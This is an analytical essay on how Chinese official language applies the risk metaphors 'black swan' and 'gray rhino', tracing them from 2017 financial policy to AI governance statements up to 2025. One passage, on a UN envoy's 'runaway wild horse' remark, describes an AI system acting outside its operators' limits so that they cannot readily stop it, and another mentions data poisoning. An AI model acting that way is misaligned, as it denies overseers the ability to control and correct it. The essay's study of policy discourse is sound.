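# Black swans and gray rhinos in Chinese official language about AI risk

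## What the two terms mean and how the Party talks about risk

The Chinese Communist Party borrowed the metaphors "black swan" (黑天鹅) and "gray rhino" (灰犀牛) from English-language books on risk. It uses "black swan" for a sudden shock that nobody foresaw and "gray rhino" for a large, visible threat that people have neglected. The pair became prominent in Party language after a *People's Daily* commentary in 2017 and a speech by Xi Jinping, the Party's leader, in January 2019. Officials, state media and Chinese scholars have since applied it to artificial intelligence (AI). The writers who made the terms famous defined them more precisely, and the one who coined "gray rhino" did so partly because she was impatient with how people were using "black swan".

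### Taleb's black swan

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former derivatives trader, published *The Black Swan* in 2007. The term comes from an old philosophical example in which Europeans were certain that all swans were white until they saw a black one in Australia. In *Prologue to The Black Swan*, Taleb (2007) defines a black swan as an event that meets three conditions. It lies outside regular expectations, because nothing in the past convincingly points to its possibility. Its impact is extreme. After it happens, people concoct explanations that make it seem predictable. Taleb's examples include the collapse of the Soviet bloc, the spread of the Internet and the market crash of 1987.

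Two of those conditions depend on the observer as much as on the event. In a footnote to a later edition of the *Prologue*, Taleb writes that a Black Swan "is not an objective phenomenon" and that the worst misreading of the book is to look for a Black Swan that is the same for every observer. The attacks of September 11, 2001 were a Black Swan for the victims but not for the perpetrators. Euromoney's *Nassim Taleb's five ways to beat black swans*, drawn from a talk to investors, gives the simpler example of Christmas, which is a black swan for the turkey but not for the butcher. So a statement that something is a black swan is incomplete unless it specifies for whom and when.

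Since nobody can forecast such events, Taleb wants people to stop trying and instead become robust, meaning able to survive being badly wrong. He advised investors to keep 70 to 90 percent of what they do at low risk, which brings the chance of ruin close to zero, and to take bold risks with the rest. He also favors small units over large ones because he thinks risk grows faster than size. For that reason, he considers a country made of many separate parts far sturdier than a concentrated one.

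### Wucker's gray rhino

Michele Wucker, a policy analyst and former financial journalist, introduced the term "gray rhino" at Davos in 2013 and published a book called *The Gray Rhino* in 2016. Macmillan's page for the book defines a gray rhino as a "highly probable, high impact yet neglected threat". The color illustrates how people overlook the obvious, since black rhinos and white rhinos are both gray but their names distract people from it.

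The gray rhino idea grew out of Argentina's debt crisis. Wucker (2016), in *Move Over, Black Swan*, a talk about the book, recalls reporting there in early 2001, about nine months before the country defaulted. Debt was rising, output was falling and money was leaving the country. A proposal to write off roughly 30 percent of the debt was going around Wall Street, and bankers telephoned Wucker to say that everyone thought this had to happen but that they would lose their jobs for saying so in public. The banks went on arranging restructurings whose fees added hundreds of millions of dollars to the debt, and eventually lost more than 70 percent. A decade later Greece was heading the same way, but traders and bankers discussed the problem openly, and in early 2012 private creditors agreed to a large restructuring. People saw the danger in both cases but acted on it only in Greece.

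Wucker describes the usual response as five stages, loosely modeled on Elisabeth Kübler-Ross's stages of grief. Her article for the World Economic Forum, *How can we overcome the most likely risks of 2016?* (2016), runs through them:

- Denial comes first. It lets people absorb a shock gradually, and it also delays them.
- In muddling, people admit the problem and find reasons not to deal with it yet. The Argentine creditors, with quarterly bonuses to protect, fit here.
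- Diagnosing means working out the causes and the right remedy.
- Panic arrives with the crisis itself. Urgency makes action likelier and good judgment less likely.
- Action comes last, often after the trampling.

Wucker points out that early in this sequence, action takes few resources and is likely to work, but people are least inclined to act.

A gray rhino is a probable, visible, high-impact danger that is being neglected. If someone is handling the danger competently, it is just a managed risk. Calling something a gray rhino is therefore an accusation, because it implies that somebody saw the danger, had a choice and let it come. Wucker intends this. In an interview with the Carnegie Council (2017), she contrasted the rhino with the elephant in the room, which everyone assumes nobody will deal with, and said she wanted "to promote some accountability and responsibility". She complained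 that decision-makers used black swans as "cop-outs", to suggest that nobody was to blame because nobody saw the danger coming. She was already thinking of AI as a gray rhino in that interview, though she was worried then about automation taking jobs, especially in economies built on manufacturing, such as China's.

### One crisis under both names

The 2008 financial crisis shows how much the choice of label depends on the observer. In *The Six Mistakes Executives Make in Risk Management*, Taleb, Goldstein and Spitznagel treated it as a case of the Black Swan problem, writing that no forecasting model had predicted its impact and that the banks' own risk models had increased their exposure. Wucker called the same crisis a prime example of an ignored gray rhino, according to *Watch out for 'grey rhino' in jungle of financial risks* (2017), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua.

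The crisis fits both descriptions. The build-up of housing debt was a gray rhino, since it lasted years and anyone could look up the figures. The shock that set off the crisis was closer to a black swan, because no one could tell from the figures which firm would fail first, on what day, or how far the losses would spread. An analyst who had followed mortgage lending could have seen the crash as a gray rhino, but for a saver whose fund manager used a measure of risk that left out such losses, it was a black swan. The crash was less of a surprise to Taleb, whose book had warned that if one bank fell, they all would.

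Taleb's prologue lists the fall of the Soviet Union and the upheaval caused by digital technology as Black Swans, while Macmillan's page lists both as gray rhinos that were "evident well in advance". A follower of Taleb could reply that people say the same about Black Swans afterwards. That is a good objection to any case assembled in hindsight, but it does not work against Argentina, where the proposed write-down and the bankers' phone calls came before the default. A warning dated before the event is the best evidence that something was a gray rhino, and the same test applies when an official uses the term.

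### Can anyone guard against a black swan?

In its texts, the Party tells officials to guard against both black swans and gray rhinos, which seems contradictory for black swans. Writing about a quarterly chart of "Black Swan" risks from the bank Société Générale, Udland (2014) argued in *NASSIM TALEB* that an event can't be a Black Swan once someone acknowledges that it is possible. The objection seems right for lists of this kind, because a planner who can name an event already regards it as within the range of regular expectations.

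People can still prepare for events they cannot predict. The first of the six mistakes described in the article by Taleb and colleagues is believing that one manages risk by predicting extreme events. According to a summary by the NC State ERM Initiative, the aim is to reduce vulnerability. A bank with plenty of capital can absorb a large loss whatever caused it. The management article *Risk as strategy* applies the same reasoning to company finances, where executives can buy protection for their most concentrated holdings while markets are calm, without knowing what will disrupt them.

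This may not fully escape the objection. Taleb imagines a legislator who forces airlines to fit locked, bulletproof cockpit doors by September 10, 2001. The law would have prevented the attacks, and the legislator would have retired in obscurity, blamed for wasting the airlines' money. But the legislator had to imagine hijackers in a cockpit. Preparing without prediction still requires some idea of what might fail, so "guard against black swans" is most sensibly read as an order to find one's own weak points and build up reserves and emergency capacity. The order is hard to enforce because nobody can tell whether the preparation worked if nothing happens, and the official in charge has a strong incentive to call any disaster a black swan.

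### The Party's own vocabulary

Chinese explanations of the two terms simplified them from the start. Yangtze IDEI's *Will the Gray Rhino Harm China's Young Market Economy?* (2017), a discussion by economists at Nanjing University, defined black swans as unforeseeable, low-probability events with huge impact, and gray rhinos as high-probability risks that follow a series of warning signs. These definitions omit Taleb's points that black swans seem predictable in hindsight and that what counts as one depends on the observer. Defined this way, the terms differ mainly in probability, and they fitted easily into the language of risk that the Party was already developing.

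The Party's broadest term for discussing risk is the overall national security outlook (总体国家安全观), which Xi unveiled in April 2014 at the first meeting of the Central National Security Commission, a Party body. (The Center for Strategic Translation translates it as "total national security paradigm.") China Leadership Monitor's *The Edge of an Abyss* treats it as more a broad framework than a set of instructions. The outlook covers traditional dangers such as foreign armies, but also pandemics, climate change, cultural security and much else. It deliberately blurs the line between foreign and domestic threats, since a local virus outbreak may become a domestic governance problem and then a dispute between great powers. At its center is political security, which in practice means the Party's hold on power. An article on a website run by the Party's personnel department compared political security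 to the heart in a body. A technology that isn't a weapon can therefore become a security matter if it could disturb public opinion or weaken the Party's control.

Bottom-line thinking (底线思维) is the method that goes with the outlook. The "bottom line" is a level below which things must not fall. A glossary entry from Xi'an International Studies University, *百个双语词汇98底线思维* (2021), translates the term as "Preparing for Worst-Case Scenarios". The method is to calculate the risks, estimate the worst that could happen, accept that it may happen, and prepare for it while working for the best result. In an article summarized by the Centre for China Analysis and Strategy, the Party theorist Xin Ming listed some of the bottom lines: nobody may challenge Party rule, there must be no systemic financial risk, and China must control key technologies. The method extends to diplomacy. Li reported in *As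 US pressure mounts, China's top party journal doubles down on long-haul preparations* that the journal *Qiushi* had urged worst-case preparation for trade talks with Washington.

This is the Party's nearest equivalent to Taleb's robustness, since both start with the outcome that must be avoided and leave forecasting for later. They differ on who should prepare. Taleb distrusts concentration and top-down planning, while the Party has responded to uncertainty by centralizing.

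The third phrase, preventing and defusing major risks (防范化解重大风险), names a standing task for Party committees and officials, and the two animals usually appear as part of it. One of the clearest examples is a program issued in May 2019 by the Party committee of Niangziguan, a town of 11,446 people in Shanxi province. *How the CCP Governs*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, translates the program. The committee invoked Xi's speech of that January, the overall national security outlook and bottom-line thinking, then told the town to be "on high alert against 'black swan' events and prevent 'gray rhino' events". The different verbs make sense because people can be alert for a shock without knowing what it is, but can prevent only a danger already in view. The program made every village accountable for results and ordered officials to stop general risks from growing into political ones.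 Responsibility is as central here as it is for Wucker, but here the Party's leaders place it on the officials below them.

### Why the exact words matter

Niangziguan's committee was not choosing its metaphors freely, because Party writers take great care with fixed political formulations, known as *tifa* (提法). According to RAND, a tifa expresses a political assessment that Party media repeat verbatim, because leaders hold that rewording it would change the assessment itself. It must also trace back to a leader or a leading institution, and Party organs must receive it in official documents, so popularity alone does not make a slogan a tifa. The China Media Project (2012) stresses that Party writers always use such phrases deliberately. The scholar Michael Schoenhals, quoted in China Heritage's *Watching China Watching*, called this regulation of language "a form of power managed and manipulated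 by the state".

A recent example is "constructive strategic stability", which Xi introduced as the new formula for relations with the United States when he met President Trump in Beijing in May 2026. Xinhua published a four-part definition, which Foreign Minister Wang Yi then explained to reporters. Clarke (2026) reads the phrase as a sign that Beijing now wants bounded competition, and notes that such formulas have long marked shifts in policy.

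A phrase's authority depends on where it appears. Party regulations quoted by the Center for Strategic Translation describe the Central Committee, the Politburo and the Politburo's Standing Committee as the Party's "brain and central hub". The Politburo, a small group of top leaders, settles most major plans before the larger Central Committee meets to approve them. The documents from these Central Committee meetings are among the most authoritative in Chinese politics. *People's Daily* is the Party's own newspaper, and Xinhua calls it the Party's "mouthpiece". The Central Party School trains senior officials and publishes *Study Times*, where theorists such as Xin Ming elaborate on what the leader has said. An article in *Study Times* is more authoritative than a professor's opinion piece in a state-run daily, but less authoritative than a Central Committee decision.

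RAND cautions that the importance of a tifa (an official formulation) does not depend on how often it is repeated, so counting occurrences is a poor guide. Repetition also doesn't prove that officials believe what they are repeating. Niangziguan's program also warned against "color revolutions", and CSIS thought this more likely reflected Xi's campaign against threats to the Party reaching the town than a real fear of revolution among its officials. Omissions are even harder to interpret. When a major Party document on AI leaves out a tifa that every official knows, the omission may signal a different assessment of the danger, or the document may just be written in the drier language of technical regulation, which has rarely included either term.

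## How the terms became a Party formula, 2017 to 2022

The formula began in finance. On July 14 and 15, 2017, China's leaders held the National Financial Work Conference, which meets every five years to set policy for banks and markets. Part of Xi's speech appears in his selected works as *Serve the Real Economy and Prevent Financial Risks* (2025). Xi said that the country's total debt had reached 247 percent of GDP at the end of 2016, up 104 percentage points since 2008. The risks he listed included shadow banking (lending outside the regulated banks), liquidity, credit, wild swings in the capital markets and property bubbles. He also said that "financial risks do not emerge suddenly," which is the idea behind the gray rhino, but neither "gray rhino" nor "black swan" appears in the published part of the speech.

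### The commentary of July 17, 2017

Two days after the conference, a front-page commentary in *People's Daily* repeated much of Xi's list and added the black swan and the gray rhino. Its unnamed author told readers to guard against both and not to take any early sign of risk lightly.

"Gray rhino" was already circulating in state media. A Chinese translation of Wucker's book had come out in February, and in March a Xinhua reporter had argued that gray rhinos were more frightening than black swans, as Du (2017) recalled in the *Xinhua Daily Telegraph*. The reporter's example was inequality, which governments had neglected for years until it helped to set off a series of black swans. But the term mattered to investors only after the Party's own newspaper used it. CNNMoney (2017) reported that Shenzhen's index of small companies fell 4.3 percent that Monday, and that ChiNext, a market for high-tech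 firms, fell 5.1 percent to its lowest close since early 2015. Investors expected a crackdown on shares bought with borrowed money. The leaders' speeches at the conference had also suggested one, so the commentary can't explain the whole fall.

Foreign and Chinese readers disagreed about who the rhinos were. *The New York Times*, quoted by China-US Focus (2017), identified them as a herd of tycoons whose conglomerates, such as Anbang, HNA and Dalian Wanda, had grown on cheap loans from state banks. Ten days after the commentary, Yang Weimin, deputy head of the Party's top economic policy office, gave reporters a different list. According to a Xinhua story reposted as ICBC's *No Change in China's Deleveraging Course* (2017), Yang named five gray rhinos:

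- shadow banking
- the property bubble
- high debt at state-owned enterprises
- local government debt
- illegal fundraising

State firms owed about 60 percent of all corporate debt, so this list was as much about the government's own companies and local officials as about private speculators.

These dangers were easier to see than to remove. In SAIF's *Identifying 'gray rhinos' key to reducing their risk* (2017), which first ran in the state-run *Global Times*, the finance professor Yan Hong pointed out that property was a pillar of the economy, so pricking the bubble might cause the crisis everyone wanted to avoid. Something similar had happened in June 2015, when regulators cracked down on borrowing to buy shares outside the brokerage system and the stock market plunged.

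Other officials soon took up the term and used it more loosely. In November Lu Lei, a deputy head of the foreign exchange regulator, said that fluctuations in growth and in the financial market were China's most serious gray rhinos, as Xu (2017) reported in *Economic, Financial Market Volatility Poses Biggest Gray Rhino Threat to China*. This was a loose use of the term, because much of the trouble with fluctuations is that nobody knows when they will come. Evidence of how widely people used the term is mostly impressionistic. Yangtze IDEI called it a buzzword within weeks of the commentary, and China Daily's *Michele Wucker's latest book is now published in Chinese* (2021) still described it as a "hot word" four years later.

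### Why the idea caught on

Wucker told the South China Morning Post, in *Beware the 'grey rhinos' of economic risk or 'prepare for pain'*, that she was "blown away" by the Chinese response to her book. Five years later, she explained the response more fully to Goldkorn in *Gray rhinos and risk awareness in China and the U.S.* When the book came out in the United States in 2016, people asked her why anyone needed a book about paying attention to obvious things. In China, it went into a third printing within three weeks, and a copy stood on Xi's bookshelf during his televised New Year's greeting for 2018. Wucker thinks Chinese people are more "risk aware" than Americans and expect their government to make decisions fast.

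One of her own stories complicates this. People in Beijing often told her that their parents wanted to buy an apartment. When she said that prices were a bubble, they would reply that the government wouldn't let anything bad happen. Such faith may make it easier for a government to act, but it also helps inflate the bubble.

She also played down the idea of neglect that had made "gray rhino" an accusation. By 2022 she was saying that a gray rhino is something "only some people neglect", and that when Chinese officials use the term they mean to deal with the problem. She therefore advised businesspeople to be careful, because the Party would probably hurt them if the risk itself didn't. As evidence she cited the property developer Evergrande, which repeated a pledge to borrow less within weeks of the commentary, and the many online lending platforms that failed the next spring. Yet Evergrande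 was close to collapse by 2021, four years after officials had named property as a gray rhino. Wucker sees a government gradually reducing the danger, but the record she gives is also compatible with the view that the danger arrived anyway. She has some stake in the more flattering reading, since her next book went on sale in China as *Gray Rhino 2*.

### How a swan sets a rhino running

The most careful Chinese analysis based on the metaphors is Luo, Liang and Yang (2017), *"Gray Rhino" and "Black Swan" for Current China's Economy*, published that December in the *Bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences*. They doubted that the items on the official list fully qualified as gray rhinos, because regulators were already watching each of them. They considered total debt the biggest gray rhino and put it at 257.8 percent of GDP in early 2017. Companies and households owed three quarters of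 their debt to commercial banks, so one borrower's default could spread through the banks to everyone else.

A large debt does no harm while borrowers can pay the interest, so Luo and colleagues worked out when they could not. A company can keep paying as long as

(sales ÷ interest-bearing debt) × (profit ÷ sales) > interest rate.

The left side is profit per yuan of debt, split into two terms to show where a weakness lies. Both terms deteriorated at state-owned enterprises between 2007 and 2016, as annual sales fell from 0.62 to 0.34 yuan per yuan of assets and the profit margin fell from 9.9 to 5.0 percent. By 2016 the product of the two terms was close to these firms' borrowing rate.

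For local governments the economists used a standard formula for debt as a share of output,

z = d/(n − i) + c·e^(−(n − i)t),

where d is the deficit before interest payments as a share of GDP, n is the growth rate of GDP before adjusting for inflation, i is the interest rate, t is time and c is a constant. If growth exceeds the interest rate, the second term fades away and debt settles at d/(n − i). If growth is below the interest rate, debt rises without limit. In 2016 four provinces were growing more slowly than the 2.9 percent at which local governments borrowed, and one of them was Shanxi, where Niangziguan is.

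Slower growth or higher interest rates could make the gray rhino charge, and a black swan could cause either. Luo and colleagues expected the swan to come from abroad and suggested it might be a war between North Korea and the United States or an all-out trade war between the United States and China. Either conflict could cut exports, which had fallen 16 percent in 2009 after the financial crisis, and slow growth until borrowers could no longer pay.

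An event that economists can list in advance is not a black swan in Taleb's sense, but any shock that slowed growth enough would set off the mechanism they describe. Their claim that the black swan would be foreign is weaker, since a virus spread from Wuhan two years after they made it. They had reasoned that the Chinese state could mobilize people and resources so quickly that no domestic surprise would spread far, and they gave the 2008 Wenchuan earthquake as an example.

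### Xi's speech of January 21, 2019

Xi applied the two terms beyond finance in a speech at the Central Party School to the Politburo Standing Committee, provincial leaders, ministers and generals. The Party did not publish a transcript, but Xinhua's official summary, which CSIS translated as *Improve Prevention and Control Capabilities, Focus on Preventing and Resolving Major Risks*, lists seven fields of major risk: politics, ideology, the economy, science and technology, society, the external environment and Party building. In the next sentence, which officials have repeated ever since, Xi told them to "be on high alert" (高度警惕) for black swans and to "prevent" (防范) gray rhinos.

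The *People's Daily* commentator had used a single verb, 防 ("guard against"), for both animals. Xi called for vigilance against black swans and prevention of gray rhinos, which is closer to what the two terms originally meant. This is the first of three matched pairs in the passage. In the second, officials must move early to prevent risks and also have clever ways of handling them when they come. In the third, they must fight a well-prepared defensive war and also take the initiative to turn danger into opportunity. The symmetry makes the passage easy to memorize and copy.

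Xi then said that preventing and defusing major risks was the "political responsibility" of Party committees, governments and leading officials at every level, and that each had to guard against risks in their own area. He wanted procedures for studying risks, assessing them before decisions were made and assigning responsibility, with each level supervising the one below.

Xi mentions AI in a separate paragraph on technology. Most of that paragraph covers weaknesses in Chinese research, such as duplicated funding and scattered teams, and his call for national laboratories and a stronger state research force. In the last sentence, he calls for faster work on a system to monitor technology security and give early warning, and for faster legislation on AI, gene editing, medical diagnostics, self-driving vehicles, drones and service robots. In the Chinese, the list of fields applies grammatically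 only to the legislation, so the warning system is for technology in general.

Xi does not call AI a black swan or a gray rhino in the summary. His warning covers seven fields, including technology, so an official who later applied the terms to AI would be extending Xi's formula naturally, but the extension would be the official's own. The request for early warning and legislation suggests that Xi regarded AI as a danger people could already see coming, which is closer to a gray rhino, though he did not say what the danger was.

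### Foresight or obedience?

Analysts had to guess what Xi was worried about. Those quoted in Cai and Leng's *Xi Jinping has issued a rallying cry* suggested debt, the current account, foreign hostility and slowing growth, and thought the speech was meant to bring senior officials into line before a year of sensitive anniversaries. Willy Lam's *Xi Jinping Warns Against the "Black Swans" and "Gray Rhinos"* (China Brief, 2019) argued that trade disputes and American containment were too familiar to count as black swans or gray rhinos, and that Xi's real fear was a popular uprising. At a meeting of police chiefs the same month, the minister of public security had told the force to concentrate on preventing a "color revolution", the Party's term for uprisings like those that toppled governments in Georgia and Ukraine. Lam also noted that Xi had combined the warning with a demand for unity with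 the Party center, which in practice meant loyalty to Xi.

Xinhua's summary clearly includes the demand for loyalty but not the color revolution, which Lam took from the police meeting. It also has a long and fairly technical passage on the economy, in which Xi asked for closer monitoring of markets, a long-term mechanism for housing and faster closure of "zombie" companies that survive only on credit. That passage would be odd if the only purpose were to frighten officials into obedience. The case for real foresight is strongest on finance, where officials had named particular dangers in 2017 and regulators had acted on some of them. It weakens as the formula covers more fields, because an order to watch seven at once gives an official little idea where to look first.

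CSIS's *Notice on the Issuance of the "Niangziguan Town Program"* (2019) gives the full text of the program that Niangziguan, a small town in Shanxi, issued in response to such an order. The program copies all three of Xi's matched pairs. The town's committee also kept the number of fields at seven, but it dropped the external environment, merged technology with the economy, and added pollution and workplace safety. The five tasks under "economic and technological" risks cover illegal fundraising, financial risk, hidden government debt, company debt and workers laid off from closing plants. None of them concerns technology. The program includes several of the gray rhinos of 2017 but not Xi's sentence on AI and gene editing. That was reasonable enough for a small town, but it also means that copying the formula, even word for word, is no sign that officials were thinking about AI.

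### Covid-19 and the question of blame

The town's May 2019 plan also required officials to control infectious diseases, including human cases of bird flu, and to "resolutely prevent" public health emergencies. This was about seven months before doctors in Wuhan raised the alarm about a new virus. Even the lowest level of government thus listed an epidemic as a foreseeable danger, though not that particular virus.

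Melanie Hart and Jordan Link nevertheless thought the outbreak fitted the definition of a black swan. In their February 2020 paper for the Center for American Progress, *Chinese President Xi Jinping's Philosophy on Risk Management*, they argued that the formula gave Xi political cover. He had ordered officials at all levels to prepare for black swans, so he could now claim to have foreseen the crisis and say that lower officials had failed to carry out his orders. Xi sent Chen Yixin to oversee the response in Wuhan. In June 2019, Chen had published a long essay explaining Xi's instructions on risk. He had told officials to hear the leaves rustle when a deer passes and to know from one changing leaf that autumn is coming, a standard that almost anyone in charge of a disaster would have failed to meet.

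Hart and Link were predicting what Xi would say, and their article gives no instance of his saying it. Chen's essay also includes an instruction to stop each layer of the system from passing blame to another, which is evidence against their reading. But the events in Wuhan fit their reading better than the idea that the demand for foresight was sincere. Doctors noticed early signs of the outbreak in late December, and the local police reprimanded them for spreading rumors. Wuhan's mayor told state media that he had needed authorization from above before he could release information about the outbreak. It is unfair to hold officials responsible for early warning if they need permission to warn. The virus was a visible danger to those doctors by the end of December, though it may not have been to Beijing.

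Chen's essay points to one reason for the silence. It ends with a call to guard against black swans and gray rhinos in online public opinion. An official following such an instruction might see a doctor's warning spreading on social media as a risk to suppress.

### The 20th Party Congress, October 2022

By 2022 the two terms had entered one of the Party's most authoritative documents, the political report that its leader delivers to the national congress every five years. In *Hold High the Great Banner of Socialism with Chinese Characteristics* (2022), Xi told the 20th Party Congress that China had entered a period in which opportunities and risks coexisted, and that black swan and gray rhino events could happen at any time. He also listed bottom-line thinking among the skills officials should improve. The official English text, published by the Beijing Municipal Government, translates this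 phrase as "considering worst-case scenarios".

This 2022 sentence drops the separate verbs used for the two terms in 2019. A black swan is, almost by definition, something that could happen at any time. It is stranger to say this of a gray rhino, which is already in view, with only the timing of its charge uncertain. The 2022 wording treats both as things that happen to the country, and so loses the distinction that made Wucker's term useful for assigning responsibility.

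## How the terms were applied to AI up to the end of 2025

ChatGPT came out six weeks after the Party congress of October 2022, and Chinese officials soon said much more about the dangers of AI. Senior leaders already had a stock phrase, used for years, that AI must be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". The Carnegie Endowment (2024) judged from the context that they were thinking of national security and sovereign control more than technical safety. Black swans and gray rhinos were part of the Party's general language about risk, and before 2025 the Party rarely, if ever, used the terms when discussing AI.

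### Warnings without the animals

On November 16, 2023, the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, warned that AI was very likely to change the country's security landscape profoundly. Global Times' *Chinese authority warns AI may greatly alter national security landscape* (2023) lists the dangers, including theft of sensitive data, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons that conceal who sent them, and the replacement of human labor, which might disrupt the economy and even politics. It also lists "data poisoning", in which someone slips malicious material into a model's training data. The report mentions neither black swans nor gray rhinos. *Polluted data poses risk to AI safety, ministry says* (Zou, 2025) reports that the ministry returned to bad training data in August 2025 and called it a fundamental challenge to AI safety.

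Officials used animal metaphors for AI, but not the black swan or the gray rhino. In July 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that AI must not become "a runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to press a stop button at critical moments. MIRI, an American nonprofit that favors international coordination on AI, quotes him in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of Chinese statements. Unlike a gray rhino, which was never under anyone's control, the runaway horse stands for loss of control, meaning an AI system that acts outside the limits its operators set and that they cannot readily stop.

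Other writers described AI risks in terms close to the black swan. In the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, the government said that AI brings risks that are "hard to foresee" (难以预知). A few months earlier, in Zeng, Chen and Li's newspaper roundtable *AI会灭绝人类?* ("Will AI wipe out humanity?"), Zeng Yi, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had said that AI, pandemics and nuclear war were all hard to foresee accurately and possibly deadly on a large scale. After a national standards committee published a framework for AI safety in September 2024, experts at Zhongguancun Laboratory, a national laboratory in Beijing, described catastrophic AI risks as "unknown unknowns".

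From 2018 to 2024, *People's Daily*, *Study Times*, the Party newspaper *Guangming Daily* and the Ministry of State Security seem to have rarely, and perhaps never, linked AI to black swans or gray rhinos. The evidence for this is weak, because one article among many thousands is easy to miss. But it is consistent with the view of Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that follows Chinese work on AI safety. Its *AI Safety in China #19* says that top officials had only rarely called any specific risk a gray rhino.

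### Ding Xuexiang at Davos

The exception came from Ding Xuexiang, who spoke at the World Economic Forum on January 21, 2025. He was then executive vice premier, head of the Party's Central Science and Technology Commission and one of the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee. He used neither term in his prepared address, Ding (2025), *Davos 2025*, where he treated AI as a source of growth and complained that the gap between rich and poor countries in AI was still widening.

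Ding Xuexiang used the term "gray rhino" afterwards, when Klaus Schwab, the Forum's founder, asked how AI and other new technologies could better serve humanity. According to the official English summary, *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai, 2025), Ding began with the example of a driver on an expressway who does not dare to step on the gas without being sure of the brakes. He said China had its regulations in place and would not "engage in excessive international competition". If countries descended into disorderly competition, he said, "it would turn into a 'gray rhino' right in front of us". He proposed a central role for the United Nations, which he said had decades of useful experience in nuclear safety and biosecurity. With strong rules that all countries had helped to write, he said, AI would become "Ali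 Baba's treasure cave" and not "Pandora's box".

English versions of Ding's remarks differ on what the gray rhino was. In the consulate's wording, the competition itself becomes one. Cao's *Chinese vice premier calls for responsible AI global governance* (2025), written for China Daily, and Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier urges tech innovations for global benefit* (2025) both say that competition "could lead to" a gray rhino. In the translation by the newsletter Geopolitechs, uncontrolled competition makes gray rhino risks "imminent", which suggests that the risks already existed and competition brought them closer. MIRI, working from a video of the session, quotes Ding as warning of what will happen if "this reckless competition" continues, which implies that the competition had already begun.

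The difference affects which danger Ding was warning about. In the China Daily and Xinhua wording, the rhino is some later disaster that he never described. If the rhino is the race itself, the danger is how governments behave, and a machine escaping control is at most one result of that. The brake metaphor connects the race to loss of control, since a driver trying to beat another car has a reason to skimp on brakes.

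Calling the race a gray rhino also implies that nobody will be able to claim surprise. Ding had just said that China would not compete to excess, so the term's implied accusation applied to other countries. No government can deal with this risk alone. Chinese regulators could largely control the gray rhinos of 2017, such as shadow banking and local debt, because they could order a bank to stop lending. They cannot order an American company to stop training a model, and if China slowed down by itself, the race might go on without it.

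### Safety concern or diplomacy?

Concordia AI took Ding's remark as a sign of heightened concern. Premier Li Qiang had stressed AI safety at Davos a year earlier, but Concordia thought Ding was the first to apply either "gray rhino" or "disorderly competition" to the international AI race. It added that earlier uses of "gray rhino" in finance had coincided with government action. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) provided other evidence that the worry was real, finding that China had begun to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks from frontier AI (the most capable models) even as it invested heavily in them.

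Two official actions on AI followed within weeks. On February 25 the government published a revised National Emergency Response Plan that listed AI safety among the risks to monitor, along with animal epidemics and financial anomalies. Three days later Xi led a Politburo study session that placed AI under public security, along with food safety and disaster prevention. Concordia traces both to a Central Committee decision of July 2024, so neither can be attributed to Ding.

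Ding's remark can be read as diplomacy aimed at his Davos audience. He spoke the day after Donald Trump's second inauguration, and Trivium China's *Ding Xuexiang reiterates China's AI positions at Davos* (2025) took his unspoken message to be that China is not the United States. *Global unity stressed at Davos* (Cao and Xing, 2025) reported that he also warned of "unimaginable" consequences if the world became divided and urged countries to oppose a Cold War mentality. Calling the AI race a gray rhino supports this position because it makes American chip export controls part of the danger and sends the problem to the UN, where China has a Security Council veto and many friends among developing countries.

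The remedy would also have constrained China little, because Ding proposed rules that everyone would write together but no limit on any Chinese model. The day before Ding's proposal, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a reasoning model that rivaled the best American ones and alarmed Washington. Three weeks later, at the AI summit in Paris, China signed the final statement, which the United States and Britain refused to sign. But the statement mostly promoted AI development, and the summit produced no concrete safety protocols.

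A government can fear a race and still hope that its rival will be the one to slow down, so both readings may be right. The best evidence for the safety reading would be an offer by China to accept a burdensome limit if others did the same, but Ding made no such offer.

Some Chinese scholars also doubted the nuclear model. In *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Beyond the trap of the nuclear analogy"), Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025) warn that classing AI and nuclear technology together as "disruptive" overlooks how differently the two work and cause harm, and that picturing the United States and China as the two sides of a new Cold War leaves out everyone else. Ding avoided the Cold War error by asking for rules from all countries, but he is open to the first objection because he did not explain why methods developed for nuclear material would work on software.

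### The Politburo session of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, Xi led a Politburo study session on AI. In the line that Chinese writers quote from it, he mentioned neither black swans nor gray rhinos. He said that AI brings development opportunities that are 前所未有 (have never existed before) and risks and challenges that are 前所未遇 (nobody has met before). English translations tend to use "unprecedented" for both, though the last character differs. The description of the risks is close to Taleb's first condition for a black swan, except that Xi was telling the Politburo to expect them.

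He did not say in that sentence what the risks were, but commentators named some. Zhang Xin, in *如何牢牢掌握AI治理主动权* ("How to keep a firm grip on AI governance"), listed algorithmic bias, misuse of data, leaks of private information, deepfakes, job losses, ethical breakdown and loss of control. Zhang also blamed "certain Western countries" for adding to the danger by blockading technology. Ding had also combined a warning about AI with a complaint about rivals, so the combination did not depend on the term "gray rhino".

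### Weng Chunlu's Chernobyl

*From second-order prevention to fourth-order avoidance* (Weng, 2025) made the fullest use of both terms for AI in 2025. Its author, Weng Chunlu, was a doctoral student at the Central Party School, and it appeared in the journal *China Soft Science*. For Weng, the black swan is AI behavior that people can neither predict nor trace to a cause, because it comes from knowledge hidden in a vast number of parameters. Weng's examples are a self-driving car that misreads a road sign and a medical system that makes a fatal error nobody can explain. The gray rhinos are social media algorithms that confine users to their own opinions, and face recognition that is biased by race. Both showed early signs, which people explained away out of habit or commercial interest.

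The gray rhinos are well chosen, since Weng says who neglected them and why. They also differ from the gray rhino that Wucker saw in AI in 2017, which was automation taking jobs. The black swans fit the term less well, because engineers know that image recognition sometimes fails, even if nobody can tell which sign a car will misread. A fatal misreading is closer to a "grey swan", which Stuff's *Could a grey swan event bring down AI* (2025) describes as a rare event that people could foresee but don't prepare for.

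After half a page, Weng drops the distinction between black swans and gray rhinos, arguing that both kinds of risk arise from the same features of AI: its reasoning is opaque to people, and it acts too fast for them to intervene, so a small error can grow into a disaster. Weng organizes the rest of the paper around the image of an AI "Chernobyl accident", in which a technology built to advance modern life causes a catastrophe that sets it back. Weng argues that ordinary risk management looks only at how a danger develops and what damage it does, and would add the nature of the AI system at the beginning and the effects on later generations at the end.

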